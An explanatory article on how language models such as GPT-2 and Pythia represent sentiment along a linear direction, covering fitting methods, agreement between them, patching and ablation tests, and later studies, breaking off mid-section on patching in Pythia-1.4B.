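# How language models represent sentiment along a direction, and how they handle negated sentiment

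## Background: the models, their activations and the test texts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a score. It is trained only to predict the next word, over billions of words of text, without labels marking a review as favourable or a customer as angry. Recognising sentiment, the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses, still helps with this task. For example, the next word after "I hated every minute of it. This movie is" is easier to predict if you know that the writer disliked the movie. So it would make sense for a model to represent sentiment somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, can investigate whether models do this and whether researchers can find, read and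 change the representation.

Negation makes the question harder. A model that only counted positive and negative words would get "not good" wrong, because the phrase is negative but contains the positive word "good".

In the central study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that sentiment lies mostly along a single direction in a model's activations, and that negating a word changes its position along that direction. The same four authors revised the study as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024).

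### "This movie was not good", step by step

The study mostly uses two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Both are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words, like the five in "This movie was not good", are normally one token each. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smallest models here). At this point, the vector for "good" is the same whether the word before it is "not" or "very".

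The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. The positive meaning of "good" is already in its vector after the lookup, so for that vector to turn negative in "not good", some later component has to add enough in the opposite direction to outweigh it.

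Layers contain two kinds of component that could do this. Attention heads move information from one token to another. At "good", a head gives a weight to each token so far and computes a value vector from each. It then takes the weighted sum of these vectors, transforms it once more, and adds the result to the residual stream at "good". A head that puts most of its weight on "not" can therefore copy information about the negation to the word it applies to. The head calculates the weights and the copied content separately, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so an experimenter can hold the weights fixed while changing the content.

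The other component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, or about 3,000 in a small model. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream at that token, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The nonlinearity allows a neuron to respond to a combination, such as an unpleasant word with "not" in front, while staying near zero for either word alone, but only after a head has copied the "not" to that position. In the usual shorthand, "7.1" or "L7H1" is head 1 in layer 7, and "L3N1605" is neuron 1605 in layer 3, with numbering starting from zero.

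Attention heads in these models can draw only on the current token and the tokens before it. In "not good", the vector at "not" therefore cannot hold any information about which word it negates, and the change from positive to negative has to happen at "good" or later. In "Good it was not", the vector at "Good" is the same as it would be in a sentence of praise that began with that word. Only the last token has access to the whole text, and the model computes its prediction from the vector there.

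To make the prediction, the model converts the final vector at the last token into one score, a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Higher logits mean more probable next tokens. After "This movie was not good" the likeliest candidates are things like a full stop or "enough", which reveal little about sentiment, so experimenters end their prompts at a point where the next word has to be a judgement. They then compare a set of $n$ positive words with a set of $n$ negative ones:

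$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{logit}(t_i^{\text{pos}}) - \text{logit}(t_i^{\text{neg}})\right]$$

For example, if the positive words score 14 on average and the negative ones 11, the logit difference is 3. For a single pair of words, a difference of 3 means the positive word is about 20 times as probable as the negative one. Tigges and colleagues prefer this measure to accuracy for much of their work because it detects small shifts that don't change the top-ranked word.

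### Directions in the residual stream

A vector of two numbers can be pictured as an arrow on a map, such as one that goes 3 km east and 1 km north. A direction is then a compass bearing, which can be written as an arrow of length one, such as 0.6 east and 0.8 north. The projection of the first arrow onto that bearing is the distance it covers along the bearing. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A negative result means that the arrow goes the opposite way along the bearing. The same arithmetic works for vectors of 768 numbers.

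A sentiment direction is a direction in the residual stream along which positive and negative text separate. Researchers fit it from the activations of contrasting words such as "great" and "terrible". A token's sentiment activation at a given layer is the projection of the residual stream at that token onto this direction. An activation of zero does not necessarily mean neutral sentiment. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, the whole range that Tigges and colleagues plot for ordinary web text is below zero, so a value has to be compared with the average.

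Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any two arbitrary directions are close to right angles. Tigges and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint that a random direction in GPT-2 small had a similarity of between 0.5% and 2.4% with the sentiment directions they had fitted. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for a similarity of 70% or 80% between directions found by two different fitting methods.

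There is no reason to expect a concept such as sentiment to correspond to just one of the residual stream's 768 coordinates, which is why researchers look for a direction instead. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every component that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour, so nothing in the design favours the individual coordinates.

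### Reading a model and intervening on it

A direction that separates positive from negative text very well is a good probe. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a probe as a simple classifier that predicts some labelled feature of the input from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it does not show whether any later layer depends on it. For example, a probe could probably also recover from the vector at "good" that the word starts with a "g", but that fact hardly influences whether the model goes on to praise the film.

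Researchers find out what the model uses by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Activation patching starts with two texts of equal length and opposite sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on the second text, but replaces one activation with the corresponding activation saved from a run on the first, then lets the model finish its computation. If the logit difference moves towards its value for the first text, the output depends on the information in that activation.

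Ablation, which needs no partner text, replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. The researcher then measures how much the model's performance drops. Both techniques can also change only an activation's component along a single direction, leaving the rest of that token's activation as it was.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). EleutherAI, a research group, built the Pythia models for this sort of research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text, the Pile, in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens. Anyone can download the models, inspect every activation and look up the training text. They are base models, without the later training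 that turns a next-word predictor into a chat assistant, and they are very small by the standards of 2026.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in the residual stream | Heads per layer | Main use in the sentiment study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 12 | 768 | 12 | Continuing movie reviews; negation |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | Comparing layers |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | Comparing layers |
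| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | Patching along the direction |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | Stories with two characters; ablation on real reviews |

Both versions of the study give the models' sizes as 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. No official model name matches the 85 million figure, which probably leaves out the parameters of the lookup tables. Pythia-160M has 85,056,000 parameters when counted that way, as Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

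### The test texts

Tigges and colleagues wrote two artificial datasets. One of them, ToyMovieReview, fills in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", always with an adjective and a verb of the same sentiment. It uses 85 adjectives (55 for fitting a direction and 30 for testing it) and 8 verbs. The body of the preprint lists 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives for fitting, but the word list in its appendix has 31 positive and 24 negative. To score the model's answer, they average over five positive words (great, amazing, awesome, good, perfect) and five negative ones (terrible, awful, bad, horrible, disgusting).

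All ten of these answer words also occur among the fitting adjectives. A model could therefore get some prompts right by repeating the adjective from a few words earlier, without using its sentiment. The 30 test adjectives, such as "stunning" and "appalling", prevent this because none of them are possible answers. However, a few of them ("modern", "ancient", "flat") carry little sentiment.

ToyMoodStory is a harder task, in which one character "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", another loves them and joins in, and both are invited to a grand gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the logit difference compares "excited" with "nervous". Every story contains both attitudes, so the positive and negative words balance out and the model has to connect each attitude with the right name. Half the prompts ask about the first character and half about the second. Pythia-2.8B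 was the smallest model found that could do this.

Neither toy dataset contains the word "not", so a direction fitted on them is fitted without examples of negation. If negated words move along that direction, the fitting procedure cannot have caused the movement. The study uses a separate set of only 27 short texts to measure negation.

People wrote the remaining texts for other purposes. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) holds 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, with human sentiment labels for each sentence and for the phrases inside it. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, most of them several sentences long. To classify a text, Tigges and colleagues add "Review Sentiment:" after it and compare the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". They keep only the examples that the model classifies correctly, which for Pythia-1.4B meant dropping 17% of the SST phrases. Starting accuracies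 of 100% in these experiments result from this selection and don't measure how well the models judge reviews. OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the data behind GPT-2, supplies random unlabelled web text for checking what a direction picks up outside film reviews.

### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

The idea that networks store concepts as directions, called the linear representation hypothesis, is older than the transformer. Tigges and colleagues cite 2013 work on word vectors by Tomas Mikolov and others for this hypothesis. In that work, the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matched the step from "king" to "queen".

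Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network had a single state of 4,096 numbers, or units, which it updated as it read the text, whereas a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. They fitted a classifier to that state, noticed that it relied on surprisingly few units, and found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on this unit sorted IMDB reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

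The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. Fixing it at 1 produced favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced complaints, with an occasional "Great little item" among them. OpenAI's announcement of the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), says the finding greatly surprised the team. It also reports the odd result that, in a sentence ending "got lost in the film", the unit's value dropped at "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, where the words are neutral. The transformer work also found sentiment stored at neutral tokens.

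A single unit is a direction that runs along a coordinate axis, and Tigges and colleagues count the sentiment neuron as evidence for a linear representation. But OpenAI's 2017 network was trained only on product reviews, where sentiment determines much of what comes next, and OpenAI reported that it performed worse the less a text resembled a review. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on many kinds of text, so a clean sentiment direction is less expected in them.

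The October 2023 preprint covers only those two families. The revision, published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, also fits directions in Gemma-2B, Qwen-1.8B and StableLM-3B. It repeats the comma experiments in other models of up to about 7 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B, and adds the test on IMDB. The negation measurements still cover only GPT-2 small and the same 27 texts.

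The abstracts of the preprint and the revision report the same measurements in different forms. According to the preprint, removing the sentiment direction eliminates 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on SST, and removing it only at commas eliminates 36%. In the revision, accuracy falls from 100% to 62%, or to 82% when the direction is removed only at commas. Guessing would give 50%, so the model starts 50 points above chance, and the drops of 38 and 18 points are 76% and 36% of that margin. The title doesn't reliably identify the version, since a NeurIPS 2023 listing of *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* has the later title but the earlier percentages.

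## Finding a sentiment direction and checking what it reads

To fit a sentiment direction, researchers need activations from positive and negative texts that differ in as little else as possible. Tigges and colleagues used ToyMovieReview for this, which has one prompt for each adjective. They ran the model on every prompt and saved the residual stream at the adjective in each layer. The words before the adjective never change and the words after it cannot affect its vector, so any difference between the vectors for "superb" and "dreadful" must come from the adjective.

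This produces 55 labelled vectors at each layer. With 55 points in 768 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if you assign the labels at random, so finding one for these vectors doesn't show that it represents sentiment. The researchers therefore held back 30 other adjectives and all of the verbs for testing. The verbs are the harder test, because a direction that only captured something specific to film adjectives would probably fail on "loved" and "despised".

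### Five ways to fit the direction

Let $a_x$ be the saved vector for prompt $x$, $P$ the set of positive prompts and $N$ the set of negative ones. The simplest method is the mean difference, which subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one:

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} a_x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a_x$$

Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit direction. The method has no settings to tune, which helps with so few examples. But it counts every word equally, so one adjective with an unusual vector can shift the result.

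2-means clustering (k-means with two clusters) does not use the labels. The algorithm starts with two centres, $c_0$ and $c_1$, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The direction is then $c_1 - c_0$. If the two clusters are the positive and the negative words, sentiment must be the main way these vectors divide. The algorithm does not identify which cluster is positive, so the researcher has to set the sign afterwards, and a bad choice of starting centres can produce a poor split.

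Principal component analysis (PCA) also ignores the labels. It finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most around their average $\bar a$:

$$\theta = \underset{\|\theta\|=1}{\arg\max} \sum_{x\in P\cup N} \left[(a_x-\bar a)\cdot\theta\right]^2$$

These adjectives all fill the same slot in the same sentence, so sentiment is a good candidate for the largest remaining difference between them. In ordinary web text, the largest difference would probably be something like grammar or word frequency. When Tigges and colleagues plotted the first two principal components for GPT-2 small, the positive adjectives formed a tight cluster and the negative ones a looser one. Adjectives and verbs that weren't used to fit the components fell on the side that matched their sentiment.

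Logistic regression does use the labels. It looks for weights $w$ that make the following probability as high as possible for positive words and as low as possible for negative ones:

$$\Pr(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot a_x}}$$

The direction is $w/\|w\|$. Borderline words influence it most, because clear cases already have a probability near 0 or 1 and leave little error to correct. This makes the method good at classifying, but the direction will also reflect any incidental feature that helps separate these particular words.

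All of these methods look only at the activations. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, also looks at what the model does with them. It patches from a positive prompt $p$ into a negative prompt $n$, but replaces only the component along $\theta$:

$$a_n \mapsto a_n + \left[(a_p-a_n)\cdot\theta\right]\theta$$

The same swap runs in the other direction too. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ until the swaps move the logit difference as much as possible.

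A simplified case shows why DAS and the mean difference can disagree. Suppose that the logit difference depends on the activation only through its projection onto a fixed direction $r$, the direction that the later layers respond to. A swap along $\theta$ then changes the output in proportion to the cosine between $\theta$ and the mean difference times the cosine between $\theta$ and $r$. This product is largest when $\theta$ lies halfway between the mean difference and $r$, so DAS agrees with the mean difference only if those two directions are the same. In a real model the later layers are not linear, so this is only a rough guide.

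Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit a dataset and can push activations into ranges that never occur in normal use. They kept the simpler methods as a check. DAS also has an advantage in any patching test because it is trained on patching.

### A worked example with four words

Imagine a model whose residual stream has only two numbers, with these invented vectors for four adjectives:

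| Word | Vector | Projection | Projection minus midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (3, 1) | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| superb | (5, 4) | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| awful | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| dull | (2, −2) | 0.4 | −1.8 |

The positive words average (4, 2.5) and the negative words average (0, −0.5), so the mean difference is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6). The projection of "good" is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0, and the same calculation gives the other values in the table.

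The sign of a projection indicates sentiment only after we centre the projection by subtracting a midpoint or an average over ordinary text. For example, "dull" has a projection of 0.4, which is slightly positive. But the positive words average 4.7 and the negative words −0.3, so the midpoint between the groups is 2.2, and "dull" is well below it.

The other methods give slightly different directions on the same four points. PCA finds (0.84, 0.54), which is 4° away from the mean difference. Logistic regression with no limit on the size of its weights converges to (0.6, 0.8), which is 16° away. On that direction, both negative words project to −0.4 and "good" projects to 2.6, a gap of 3.0 between the closest members of the two groups. On the mean difference, the gap between "dull" and "good" is only 2.6. Logistic regression widens the narrowest gap, and how far out "superb" is has little effect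 on the result.

Clustering the words with 2-means recovers the right groups, and therefore the mean difference, but only by a small margin. The squared distances from each word to its cluster's centre add up to 19 for the correct split and 20 for a split that puts "superb" in one cluster and the other three words in the other. From some starting points, the algorithm stops at this second split, which gives a direction that is 8° off. With 55 words in a space of hundreds of dimensions, a few misplaced words can cause a larger error.

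### How well the methods agree

Tigges and colleagues describe the fitted directions as extremely similar and suggest that all of them are noisy approximations of a single direction. In the preprint, they reported figures only for GPT-2 small. In the revision, they base the claim on Pythia-2.8B and put three newer models in an appendix, where the directions are much less similar. The figures below are cosine similarities in the first layer.

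| Model | DAS and 2-means | DAS and mean difference | 2-means and mean difference | Logistic regression and mean difference | 2-means and logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 72.6% | 86.9% | 83.1% | 99.1% | 79.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 82.4% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 58.5% | 80.3% | 69.9% | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 55.0% | 63.0% | 84.9% | 81.4% | 45.8% |
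| StableLM-3B | 29.5% | 68.7% | 49.5% | 99.9% | 47.6% |

These cosine similarities are easier to judge as angles. In GPT-2 small, 99.1% corresponds to about 8° and 72.6% to about 43°. In StableLM-3B, 29.5% corresponds to about 73°, which is closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

Even 29.5% is far above chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 2% in the larger models, and the highest similarity with a random vector in any of the five models was 5.0%, in Qwen-1.8B. But a cosine of 29.5% still means that only 9% of each unit vector's squared length lies along the other.

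The near-perfect match between logistic regression and the mean difference is also weaker evidence than it looks. With equal numbers of positive and negative words, a logistic regression that starts from zero weights takes its first step exactly along the mean difference. Standard software normally adds a penalty that keeps the weights small, and a solution with small weights points in nearly the same direction as that first step. The two methods may therefore agree because they are nearly the same calculation, which would leave Gemma-2B's lower figure of 81.4% unexplained.

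The other columns allow a better test of the claim about noise. If two methods estimate the same direction with unrelated errors, those errors are almost at right angles to each other, as random directions are. The cosine between the two estimates should then be close to the product of their cosines with the true direction. The true direction is unknown, but the mean difference can stand in for it. For DAS and 2-means in GPT-2 small, the product is 0.869 × 0.831 = 72.2%, and the measured value is 72.6%. In Pythia-2.8B, both are 82.4%. The products for Qwen-1.8B and Gemma-2B, 56% and 53%, are also close to the measured 58.5% and 55.0%. For StableLM-3B the product is 34%, so two poor estimates of one direction would produce most of the large disagreement between the methods.

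This supports Tigges and colleagues, but it does not prove that the model uses the mean-difference direction. "Approximation" is also a loose term here, since the 2-means direction in StableLM-3B is 60° from the mean difference.

Gemma-2B fits the account less well. Its mean-difference direction is 32° from the 2-means direction and 36° from the logistic regression direction, and those two are 63° apart. Since 63° is nearly the sum of the other two angles, the 2-means and logistic regression directions deviate from the mean difference in almost opposite ways. Unrelated errors would hardly ever do this, so something systematic separates the two directions, but the published figures do not show what.

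The choice of method makes a modest difference for GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8B, the models used for most of the later results. It matters more for the newer models, where a claim about "the" sentiment direction means little unless the method is given.

### Reading ordinary web text

A direction that five methods agree on could still represent something other than sentiment, such as how informal a word is or how often it appears in reviews. To check this, Tigges and colleagues used the directions to compute the sentiment activation of OpenWebText tokens in the first layer. They divided the range of values into 20 buckets of equal width and drew 20 tokens from each. They asked GPT-4 to label each of these tokens as positive, neutral or negative, showing it about 20 tokens of surrounding text.

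GPT-4 labeled most tokens at the low end of the range negative, most at the high end positive and most in the wide middle neutral. The researchers' examples go well beyond film adjectives and include nouns such as "joy" and "misery", medical terms such as "remission" and "migraine", and names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad.

Neutral words spread over a wide range of values along the direction, though they would all have roughly the same value if it carried only sentiment. Tigges and colleagues attribute this spread to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so unrelated properties of a word affect its sentiment activation. A small difference in activation between tokens in the middle of the range may therefore have nothing to do with sentiment.

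For a numerical score, the researchers classified only the tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% of sentiment activations and compared the result with GPT-4's labels:

| Method | GPT-2 small, preprint | GPT-2 small or Pythia-2.8B, revision | Gemma-2B, revision | StableLM-3B, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-means | 78% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| PCA | 81% | 82.2% | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Mean difference | 80% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
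| Logistic regression | 89% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| DAS | 86% | 80.8% | 92.9% | 83.6% |

It is unclear which model the second column of figures describes. The revision prints the same five numbers for both GPT-2 small and Pythia-2.8B. Two different models are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point on all five methods, so one of the tables is almost certainly a copying error. The main text reports over 90% for GPT-2 small, which suggests the numbers are from that model. If so, Pythia-2.8B has no published accuracy for this test.

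If the column does belong to GPT-2 small, the same measurement rose by 8 points for 2-means and fell by 5 for DAS between the two versions. The revision's prompt to GPT-4 adds the options "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative", which may account for part of the change. In either case, gaps of a few points between methods are too small to rank them.

The test has other limitations. It covers two tokens in every thousand and doesn't measure how often a positive word fails to reach the extreme. The labels come from another language model, GPT-4, and the preprint reports only a "cursory human sanity check" of them. GPT-4 could also see the words around each token, while a token's vector in the first layer mostly reflects the word itself. The test does show that when the sentiment activation is very high or very low, the word is usually positive or negative, in text unrelated to films.

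In StableLM-3B, the 2-means direction is far from the mean difference and classifies sentiment much less accurately, at 77.7% against 90.2%, as one would expect of a noisy estimate. In Gemma-2B, however, the 2-means and DAS directions are the two most accurate, at almost 93% each, even though they are 57° apart. Two quite different directions can therefore classify extreme sentiment equally well, so high accuracy does not identify a unique direction or settle whether sentiment needs more than one dimension.

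### Verbs, adverbs and French

The held-out words provide a cleaner test because their sentiment is clear and no second model has to label them. Tigges and colleagues fitted 2-means on the adjectives at every layer of several GPT-2 models, then classified new words at the same layer. In GPT-2 small, this method classified every held-out adjective correctly from the initial lookup through layer 9. Its accuracy on verbs was 83.3% immediately after the lookup and 100% at layers 1 to 11. The percentages for both are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that each test set had only a dozen or so items, so one mistake probably lowers accuracy by about 8 points.

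Adverbs were much harder. The researchers used sentences of the form "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination", which share neither the topic nor the grammar of the film reviews. Right after the lookup, GPT-2 small scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Its score rose unevenly to 84.2% at layer 6, then fell to 60.5% at layers 10 and 11. GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, stayed near 50% for the first six and peaked at 94.7% at layer 11.

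This pattern is evidence against the direction only reflecting which words have similar entries in the lookup table, because results for adverbs would then be best at the start. The improvement in the middle layers suggests that the model computes something there that different kinds of word share. Tokenization may also contribute, since many adverbs are long and may split into several tokens, which the early layers would first have to combine.

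At the last layer of GPT-2 small, the accuracy of 2-means drops from 91.7% to 33.3% on adjectives, from 100% to 58.3% on verbs and from 60.5% to 31.6% on adverbs. GPT-2 medium also falls to 58.3% on verbs and 50.0% on adverbs at its last layer, but still gets 83.3% of adjectives right. A likely reason is that the final vector has to determine the next token, which is much the same after "superb" as after "dreadful". Sentiment may then no longer be the main difference between the vectors, so 2-means would split them by something else. These tables cover only 2-means, so they don't show whether the supervised methods would still find sentiment at that layer.

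The French test is the most striking but the least rigorous. The researchers took the direction 2-means found from English adjectives and applied it to the opening paragraphs of *Harry Potter* in French. They highlight phrases such as "gris et triste" (grey and sad), "la plus sinistre" (the gloomiest) and "bon à rien" (good-for-nothing). They judged by eye that the readings were intuitive and did not score them. The readings made sense only in intermediate layers and not in the first couple, which the researchers attributed to poor tokenization of French words.

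It is also unclear which model produced the French result. One caption names the seventh layer of Pythia-1.4B, while another caption and the text name Pythia-2.8B, described as the smallest model that showed any hint of the effect. The test is a reason to expect some transfer between languages, but it doesn't measure how much.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) looked for sentiment in three of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained twelve kinds of classifier on activations from every layer, using three sets of film reviews. With the last token's activation, the best classifiers reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers of all three models. Logistic regression and another linear method did about as well as the best non-linear one. We would expect this if positive and negative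 reviews separate along a direction, because a curved boundary would have given the non-linear method an advantage.

Classifiers often did better using activations from all the tokens than from the last token alone. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier on the last token got 92.7% of IMDB reviews right, compared with 95.8% for one that combined the average, maximum and minimum over all the tokens. The smallest model's activations also contained information about sentiment that was missing from its answers. When Di Palma and colleagues asked it to classify sentences from SST-2 (a version of SST), it got 72.1% right, while a classifier on its activations got 94.5%. In the largest model this gap was much smaller, at 93.4% and 96.1%.

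These classifiers learned from thousands of labelled reviews, and some used vectors three times as long as the residual stream. The results confirm that sentiment is linearly readable in Llama, but not that a direction fitted on a few dozen adjectives would work as well there.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct support, using the mean difference in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The researchers had GPT-4o write 3,536 matched texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event appears with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. The researchers fitted the direction on 155 events and compared it with the average positive-negative difference for 33 held-out events. The median cosine was between 0.953 and 0.975, which is an angle of about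 13° to 18°.

This result is better controlled than the one from ToyMovieReview because the topic varies from event to event but stays the same within each pair. But it describes averages, which cancel whatever is peculiar to each pair. For an individual pair of texts, the direction captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, so the difference is typically 57° to 66° away from the direction. Du and colleagues found that the remainder partly reflects tone and audience.

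Topic is a confound for any sentiment direction, because good and bad texts tend to be about different things. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, addressed this with triplets of sentences in which someone gets accepted into a PhD programme, gets rejected from it, or just receives an email about it. He tested whether the good news raised a score for congratulatory next words, relative to the neutral sentence, and the bad news lowered it. If a model recognised only the topic, the score would move the same way in both cases. The score rose for good news and fell for bad news in 69% of the triplets for Llama-3.2-1B, 80% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85% for Qwen2.5-3B. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but two independent guesses would both be right only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than he claims. However, the "negative" words in the score are mostly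 flat ones such as "okay" and "noted", so it measures warmth against indifference more than good against bad.

Other work found a similar axis without fitting a direction to separate positive from negative. At Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than any in the original study (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they recorded the model's activations on short stories about each emotion and subtracted the average for the other emotions. They then ran PCA on these vectors and interpreted the top component as valence, the positive or negative quality of an emotion. They used no valence labels to find this component, so the fact that the emotions differ most along it is evidence that the valence axis is prominent.

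van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis in two open models. The top component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with the 0.81 reported for Claude. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* adds the human comparison that the OpenWebText test lacked. It derives axes for valence and arousal (how intense or calm an emotion is) from emotion vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, and reports that projections onto these axes correlate with people's ratings of 44,728 words.

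Newer studies found sentiment at different depths depending on the model and what was measured. Van der Ben and colleagues found valence strongly present in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and much weaker towards the end. In Apertus-8B, it was absent from the early layers and emerged at mid-depth. Di Palma and colleagues got their best last-token results in Llama from the middle layers for positive and negative sentiment, but from layers near the start for specific emotions. The middle-layer peak in GPT-2 therefore doesn't hold for every model, so anyone fitting a sentiment direction in a new model has to test each layer.

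## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction that separates "superb" from "dreadful" might not affect the model's predictions, because later layers could read sentiment from elsewhere in the residual stream. Tigges and colleagues tested this by changing the sentiment activation while the model was processing a text and measuring the effect on its answer.

Researchers mainly used two tests. Directional patching replaces a text's activation along the sentiment direction with that of a text with the opposite sentiment, to test whether this is enough to change the model's answer. Directional ablation replaces the activation with an average, to test whether the model can answer correctly without it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if the model also represented sentiment along another direction, it might still answer correctly after the ablation, even though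 it normally used both directions.

### Changing one component and leaving the rest

Let $a$ be the residual stream at one token of the text that the model is processing, $b$ the residual stream at the same position in the partner text, and $d$ the sentiment direction, with length one. Directional patching makes the same replacement that DAS uses in training:

$$a \mapsto a + \left[(b-a)\cdot d\right]d$$

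The part in square brackets is a single number, the difference between the two sentiment activations. Multiplying it by $d$ gives a step along the sentiment direction, and adding that step to $a$ changes the token's sentiment activation to match its partner's.

For example, suppose the vector for "good" is $a = (3, 1)$, the vector for "awful" is $b = (-2, 1)$, and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. The difference $b - a$ is $(-5, 0)$, and its projection onto $d$ is −4. The patched vector is therefore $(3, 1) - 4 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (-0.2, -1.4)$. Patching changes the projection from 3.0 to −1.0, the same as for "awful". The rest of the vector for "good", after subtracting the part along $d$, stays at $(0.6, -0.8)$, so the result is not the vector for "awful".

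Directional ablation needs no partner. If $r$ is the residual stream at a token and $m$ is the average projection over a dataset, the replacement is:

$$r \mapsto r - (r\cdot d)\,d + m\,d$$

The four invented adjectives had an average projection of 2.2. Ablation sets each word's projection to this average, which turns "good" into $(2.36, 0.52)$ and "awful" into $(0.56, 2.92)$. A later layer that reads only this direction now gets the same value for both words. The words still differ in the perpendicular direction, so a layer that reads sentiment from there would be unaffected.

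Using the average matters because zero is not neutral. For example, setting every sentiment activation in the first layer of Pythia-2.8B to zero would make each token look more positive than almost any real word.

The formulas in Tigges and colleagues' glossary omit the final factor $d$, so they subtract a plain number from a vector. Their description of changing a single dimension makes the intended operation clear. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models represent the language of a text, includes the factor in the same kind of ablation, $h - [(h-\mu)\cdot d]\,d$, where $\mu$ is an average activation. This equals the formula above when $m = \mu \cdot d$.

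### Measuring a reversal

Tigges and colleagues score each patching experiment in two ways. One is the logit flip rate, the share of examples in which the logit difference changes sign. The other measures how far the logit difference moves. They scale it so that 0% means no change and 100% means that the logit difference has reversed its sign and kept its size. If $L$ is the logit difference before patching and $L'$ the value afterwards, this amounts to:

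$$\text{shift} = \frac{L - L'}{2L}$$

Suppose the model favours the positive words by 3. If patching reduces this to 1.5, the shift is 25%. If it reduces it to 0, so that the model favours neither set of words, the shift is 50%. A shift of 100% takes it to −3. An example therefore flips only when its shift passes 50%. A direction can substantially influence many answers and still flip few of them, so weak effects look smaller when measured by the flip rate than by the shift.

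### Patching in Pythia-1.4B

The toy test used ToyMovieReview prompts with adjectives that the researchers had not used to fit the direction. They patched the sentiment activation at the adjective and the verb, one layer at a time. The prompts in a pair differ only in those two words, so replacing the full vectors at both positions right after the embedding lookup would be the same as swapping the words. Directional patching changes only the component along the sentiment direction, which is one of 2,048.

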